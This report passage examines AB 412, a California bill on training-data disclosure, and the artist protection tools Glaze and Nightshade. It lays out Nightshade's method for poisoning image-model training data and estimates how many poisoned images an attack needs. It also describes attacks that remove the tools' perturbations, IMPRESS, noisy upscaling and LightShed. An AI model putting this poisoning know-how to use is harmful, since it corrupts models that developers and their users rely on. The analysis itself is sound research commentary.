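Zhao's lab fingerprinted all 6.4 million Wikipedia articles, 72 gigabytes of text, in about 3.7 hours on one 2024 processor, or roughly 19.5 gigabytes an hour. At that speed, fingerprinting the 378-terabyte November 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, would take about 19,400 hours, a little over two years. This is close to Zhao's figure of about 19,000 hours.

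Dividing the job among 1,000 such processors would cut it to about 19 hours. Zhao estimated 2.5 hours for a cluster that size, which would require each machine to run nearly eight times as fast as the one in his test, presumably by using several cores at once.

He also projected two to three hours on a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, but that looks optimistic. At his figure of 9.5 billion hashes a second, the chip would take about 11 hours to hash a window at every byte of the snapshot. Zhao acknowledged that the storage would also have to deliver data fast enough. Even so, the computing cost would be trivial for a company that trains large models. Image collections take up far more space than text, and Zhao gave no timing for them.

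The harder requirement is the developer's cooperation, because only the developer has the data. The developer has to run the search and report the result honestly, and an artist can't independently check that it searched everything. A match would show that a copy of the work was in the data, but not that the copying was illegal or that the model learned the artist's style from it. An empty result also wouldn't rule out that a hobbyist had fine-tuned a model on the work at home.

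### The objections, and a bill that tested them

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 412 would have required AI developers to tell copyright owners which of their works were in the training data. The Concept Art Association, which hosted the town hall where Zhao met Ortiz, was one of its sponsors. Under the version that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, a copyright owner could send a developer the registration numbers of their works. The developer would have 30 days to search its training data, using approximate fingerprints or an equivalent method where appropriate, and list any of the works it found. An owner who got no answer could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, and each day of delay counted as a violation. The bill exempted models trained only on public datasets, and it covered only registered works and some old sound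 recordings.

Lemley's warning that individual consent would end or skew AI training applies to Ortiz's demands more than to this bill. He also argued that compensation would be small. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion and had trained on more than a billion images, he said, so giving artists half the company would pay them 50 cents an image. At that rate, McKernan's roughly 50 paintings in LAION-5B would earn about $25. This is a good reason to doubt that payment for training would support many careers, though artists could still reasonably want the right to refuse.

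Lemley would rather regulate what models produce. He thinks copyright is right not to protect style, but said the law might treat it as a problem when an AI product deliberately imitates a particular artist by name. In 2023, Adobe's general counsel had proposed a similar rule to the Senate, a federal right against intentional impersonation of an artist's style. Such a rule would address mimicry more directly than a ruling on training data, and could apply to a company that sells imitations of Ortiz's work. It would be much harder to enforce against people running fine-tuned models on their own computers, and it would not help artists who object to their work being used for training at all. Zhao did not respond to Lemley at the hearing, but Bauer-Kahan agreed that outputs matter, while saying she had never heard artists ask to shut AI down. AB 412 required neither consent nor payment, so a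 developer could have complied with it and continued training.

OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, urged lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses such as deepfakes instead of the development of general-purpose tools, that copyright is a matter for Congress, and that AI companies and rights holders were increasingly making deals. Jason George, an actor speaking for the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, replied that a deal with a record label does not necessarily protect individual artists.

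Other opponents of the bill feared that it would expose proprietary information. Zhao answered that a fingerprint search finds only near-verbatim copies of other people's work, so it would not match data a company created itself. Ortiz said in the public comments that artists' copyrighted works "aren't tech industry trade secrets".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that compliance was practically impossible. Mullin (2026), in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, pointed out that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works and that owners can register some works without making a sample public. The office has an online catalog going back to 1978, but people search it by details such as title, name or registration number, so a developer can't use it to check whether an unlabeled picture is registered.

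This was a strong objection to making developers identify every registered work in advance. It is weaker against the version of June 11, a week after Mullin wrote, which required a search only when an owner asked. The owner could then give the developer a fingerprint to search for. But unlike earlier versions, this one did not list fingerprints among the things an owner would submit, and it did not require owners to send a copy suitable for training. A developer with only a registration number would have had to ask for more before it could run Zhao's comparison.

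Mullin also argued that small developers would struggle with the costs, which is a fair point because the exemptions left out many independent and nonprofit projects. Mullin's claim that content companies already "have no problem" suing doesn't address the Glaze Project's premise, which concerns individual artists.

AB 412 did not become law. The Assembly passed it 45 to 16 in May 2025, but it stalled that summer and carried over to 2026. Two Senate committees then approved it, the second by 12 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. CalMatters' *AB 412* records that it was "held under submission" in committee on August 13, 2026, which meant it went no further. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need a new bill.

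California's AB 2013 already requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. An artist can learn from the summary that a dataset includes copyrighted material, but not whether it includes a particular painting.

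## Whether Glaze and Nightshade shift power toward artists

Artists who can't afford a lawsuit, and whose opt-outs scrapers may ignore, can still alter their pictures with Zhao's tools, Glaze and Nightshade, before posting them. Zhao hopes this will give some power back to artists, according to the World Economic Forum's *What is Nightshade* (2023). Glaze protects the artist who uses it, and it works if a model fine-tuned on that artist's pictures imitates them poorly. Nightshade does little for any single user, but Zheng called it "a collective copyright protection" on the podcast Big Brains. If enough people use it, training on unlicensed pictures becomes expensive, and developers may find it cheaper to pay for licenses.

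### How Glaze changes a picture

Glaze starts by choosing a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own. It then uses an image model to repaint the artist's picture in that style, keeping the subject and layout the same. Finally, it searches for a small change to the original that makes a model's features for it resemble those of the repainted version. Shan and colleagues write the search as follows:

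minimize Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) over δ, subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the artwork, δ is the change, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is the repainted version. Dist measures how far apart two sets of features are. As before, Φ extracts the features and p limits how visible the change may be. The original and the repainted version show the same subject, so their features differ mostly in style, and the search uses nearly all of the allowed change to alter the style features. A model fine-tuned on many pictures altered this way connects the artist's name with a blend of the two styles.

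The researchers tested Glaze on the work of four current and nine historical artists. Artists looked at four imitations beside four originals and rated how well Glaze had protected the style. Without Glaze, 4.6% rated the protection successful. With Glaze at p = 0.05, 93.3% did. The rate was still 87.2% when a quarter of the pictures used for fine-tuning were treated with Glaze, and above 85% when the researchers tried to remove Glaze's changes with common image-processing methods. Glaze also worked against Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains models on pictures its customers upload.

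Raters could count a blurry or ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, which is reasonable because few clients would buy one. But this means part of the measured protection came from the clean-up methods of early 2023 being crude, and someone could improve those methods.

### How well the protection has lasted

In late 2023 another research group published IMPRESS, a method for cleaning Glazed pictures. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, tested it with that group's code. IMPRESS left obvious flaws in imitations of Ortiz and Van Deun, whose styles image models had learned much less well than Monet's, and it blurred even pictures that had never been Glazed. They also objected that the IMPRESS group had relied on an automated score for whether an imitation belongs to the right genre, since even a very bad cubist painting counts as cubist. These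 are fair points, but the reply supports them with sample images and no ratings, so it shows that IMPRESS can fail but not how often.

A peer-reviewed study the next year, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, was much more damaging. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on protected pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists. Crowd workers compared each resulting imitation with one based on the same artist's unprotected pictures. If they preferred the imitation based on protected pictures half the time, the protection had no effect.

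The researchers scored 30% against Glaze 1.1.1 without trying to get around it, just by fine-tuning with a different off-the-shelf program. They calculated that Glaze's original results implied a score of at most 10%. Noisy upscaling, which replaces much of a picture's fine detail with detail generated by an image model, raised the median to 40%. Across the three protection tools in the study, it worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), so the main objection to IMPRESS did not apply.

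When the researchers took the best result from four attack methods, the imitations were indistinguishable from the unprotected baseline for most artists. This comparison slightly favors the attack, because the baseline used only one attempt, but a real forger can also make several attempts and keep the best.

The crowd workers were not artists, and the Glaze team had warned that such raters often can't judge mimicry well. Hönig and colleagues had approached artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that ordinary viewers matter too because they may be the customers. That seems right for online print sales, but less so for a film studio whose art director would look more closely. Protection also varied widely between artists, and Glaze gives them no way to check how vulnerable they are.

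Glaze 2.0 was released after the user study ended, and the researchers found that it did not stop their methods either. The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0, and it released version 2.1 to resist the attack. It also argued that the method destroys detail in the art along with the protection, especially in faces and textured work. The project had based that judgment on its own reconstruction of the attack. When the researchers shared their code, that code produced better images than the reconstruction.

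The project says that Glaze 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, but gives examples rather than a success rate. It also says that the noisy upscaling attack tends to work best on pictures with clear colors and little texture, such as cartoons and anime. Glaze's changes are already most visible in cartoonists' work, so cartoonists may get the least protection as well as the most noticeable changes.

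For *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues altered pictures with the public tools and trained a model to recognize the resulting pattern. LightShed suppresses a picture's content, estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms. Its developers report that it also defeats Glaze, but the summary on the LightShed website lists no versions, so it is unclear whether this includes Glaze 2.1.

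None of this contradicts the Glaze Project's website, which warns that Glaze is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and that a future method could expose pictures it now protects. But the same page says that adding noise, resizing, compressing or smoothing a picture does not break Glaze, and its list of known attacks omits LightShed. An artist who reads the page could easily become too confident in Glaze's protection.

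### Pictures that someone has already copied

The Glaze Project compares its tools to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. The comparison overlooks that updating Glaze can't change a picture someone has already saved, whereas a spam filter mainly needs to protect future mail. A forger can keep the old copy until a better attack appears, then use it to imitate the artist's style.

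When the host of Big Brains raised this problem, Zhao replied that artists can replace old pictures on their websites with Glazed or Nightshaded ones, which AI companies will scrape as fresh content. This would help somewhat, because a developer who downloads from an old LAION-5B link after the swap would get the altered version. But it doesn't help against anyone who already has the original or finds it in an internet archive.

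An established artist's older, unprotected pictures may be enough to copy their style, since fine-tuning needs so few. Someone who could reliably detect altered pictures could train only on the unaltered ones, and the 87.2% result for partly protected portfolios would no longer hold. Glaze also does little for a style that image models can already imitate. In March 2025, ChatGPT users needed only a prompt to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli.

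Hönig and colleagues claim that a protection tool may mislead artists into posting work they would otherwise have held back. The Glaze Project attributes to them the broader view that imperfect protection leaves artists worse off than none. For an illustrator who has to post to find work, Glaze is probably still worth using if the visible change is acceptable, because it makes imitation harder for some forgers and takes only a few minutes per picture. It is not a good reason for an artist who has kept a portfolio offline to post it.

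### Closed code

Keeping Glaze's code closed probably deters some attackers, but it has not stopped capable researchers. Hönig and colleagues asked for the code, didn't get it, and ran the Windows application instead. Foerster and colleagues needed only the tools' output. Anyone who can download Glaze can make as many pairs of original and altered pictures as they like, and the team can't prevent that without withholding Glaze from artists.

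Because Glaze's code is secret, outside researchers can't easily find out why Glaze weakened under a different fine-tuning program, or test a planned version before artists rely on it. Code sharing has been rather one-sided, since both the IMPRESS group and Hönig and colleagues gave their code to the Glaze team. The LightShed researchers share theirs on request, for research only. The Glaze team could do the same, which would allow independent tests without making the code public.

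### How Nightshade is supposed to work

Nightshade uses nearly the same mathematics to change what a picture seems to show. Zhao's example is a photo of a cow in a green pasture. A person still sees a cow, and the caption still says "cow", but the model detects a 1960s car. If x is the cow picture and a is a picture of a car, Nightshade looks for a change δ as follows:

minimize Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(a)) over δ, subject to |δ| < p

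Zhao says that 100 to 200 such pictures can train a model to associate cows with four wheels and a bumper. Someone who then asks for a cowboy riding a cow gets a cowboy sitting on the hood of a car.

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues report results with 50 to 200 altered pictures per concept. The number needed grows with the number of clean pictures of the same subject and is about 2% of that number, so 200 altered cow pictures would be enough against about 10,000 clean ones. An attack on a model trained with a million clean cow pictures would need about 20,000 altered ones in the training data, all pushing the model toward the same wrong concept. Zhao's figure shows how potent the method is, but it is too low for a common subject in a very large dataset.

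Rare subjects are easier to poison. The researchers suggest that Disney might apply Nightshade to its own pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with others on "mermaid". Disney presumably controls a large share of the Cinderella pictures online, while a freelance illustrator who paints dragons controls a tiny share of the dragon pictures and depends on thousands of strangers to poison theirs too. Nightshade's leverage, like that from lawsuits, may therefore go mostly to companies with large catalogs.

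### Would it make licensing the cheaper choice?

The Nightshade team says its goal is to raise the cost of unlicensed training until licensing becomes a viable alternative. It describes the effect as a "small incremental price" on each scraped item, in a statement quoted by *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024). Licensing pays only if:

license fees < screening cost + (chance of damage × cost of damage)

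The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 10 million artworks. A poisoned model would cost the developer $20 million, mostly in delays and lost customers. Without screening, the chance of poisoning is 30%. A detector that costs a tenth of a cent per artwork cuts that chance to 1%.

| | No screening | Cheap detector |
|---|---|---|
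| Screening cost | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected damage | $6,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost of scraping | $6,000,000 | $210,000 |
| Highest license fee worth paying, per picture | 60 cents | About 2 cents |

The developer would pay the 50 cents an image that Lemley mentioned to California legislators if it had no detector, but would refuse to pay even 5 cents if it had one. The most it would pay may be lower still, because it could also use older datasets or pictures by people who don't use Nightshade.

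The argument therefore depends on detection staying expensive or unreliable. Shan and colleagues pointed out that any filter would have to handle millions or billions of pictures. But if LightShed's 99.98% accuracy held up at that scale, only about four of the 20,000 altered cow pictures would get through. Artists would need about 100 million altered cow pictures to get 20,000 past the filter. A new version of Nightshade might fool the detector for a while, but developers could download that version and use it to retrain the detector.

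The researchers have a good fallback argument: if a developer detects altered pictures and throws them out, Nightshade has acted as a "do-not-train" filter. The artist gets no money, but the pictures stay out of training, which opt-outs are supposed to ensure and often don't. This works only if the developer discards the pictures, and LightShed can also remove the perturbation, so the developer could train on them anyway.

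The law might discourage developers from removing the protection. US law generally forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and in their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues suggested that Glaze could count as one. They called this an open question, and it seems a difficult case to win, since anyone can still view a Glazed picture. But the tools could help artists in court even after they fail technically, because a developer who deliberately strips out the protection would have trouble claiming not to know that the artist objected.

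### Has it changed what developers do?

So far, the evidence that Nightshade deters AI developers is mostly that content owners are interested in it. Shan and colleagues say they began talks with several companies that wanted to use Nightshade on their own material, and Chicago magazine reports that entertainment companies approached the lab. Neither source names a deployed commercial model that Nightshade has harmed, or a license that an AI developer signed because of it. Nightshade may still have had an effect, since developers might keep quiet about damage or filter out altered pictures without telling anyone, but deterrence remains a hypothesis. Licensing deals in general don't confirm it, because developers also sign them to settle lawsuits or to get material they can't scrape.

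Zhao told Big Brains in August 2024 that large language models were plateauing because there was not enough data in the world to keep improving them, but they have improved enormously since then, including in mathematics and programming. The case for Nightshade depends on developers wanting new human-made pictures enough to care about losing them or having to clean them, which can be true without a plateau. New characters and styles probably sustain some of that demand. But if developers can improve image models with older or licensed pictures, artists who withhold new work have less bargaining power.

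### Is it fair to poison a model?

Breen notes in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some critics compare Nightshade to illegal hacking. The comparison is weak because a hacker breaks into someone else's system, whereas the artist alters their own picture and a developer chooses to copy it. Zheng defends the tool by saying that developers who get consent and pay have nothing to fear: "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine."

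That is true of a developer who gets clean files directly from artists, but less true of everyone else. Because the European opt-out doesn't cover scientific research, a university lab there could obey the law and still train on Nightshaded images. A small nonprofit may rely on a public dataset without knowing which pictures in it have been altered. The people who use an open model did not choose its training data. Zheng could reply that the lab and the nonprofit also took pictures without asking, but this treats every unlicensed use as equally wrong, and many people who object to Midjourney would not object to a medical imaging researcher.

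Glaze raises this worry much less. Shan and colleagues found that a captioning model could still describe Glazed pictures correctly, probably because Glaze changes style but not subject. Stanley Wu, a doctoral student in the lab, later told Chicago magazine that he was studying how to confuse image-captioning models. Blind people use similar models to learn what a picture shows, so a tool that made those models unreliable could hurt people who have nothing to do with scraping.

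The damage from Nightshade is likely to be modest, since a model that draws cows badly is mostly a nuisance, and detectors such as LightShed can protect both careful researchers and careless companies. Artists could reduce the risk further by labeling their pictures as Nightshaded, and a developer who ignored the label would have little ground for complaint. Developers who respected it would keep a working model, but they would have to leave the picture out or ask the artist for a clean copy.
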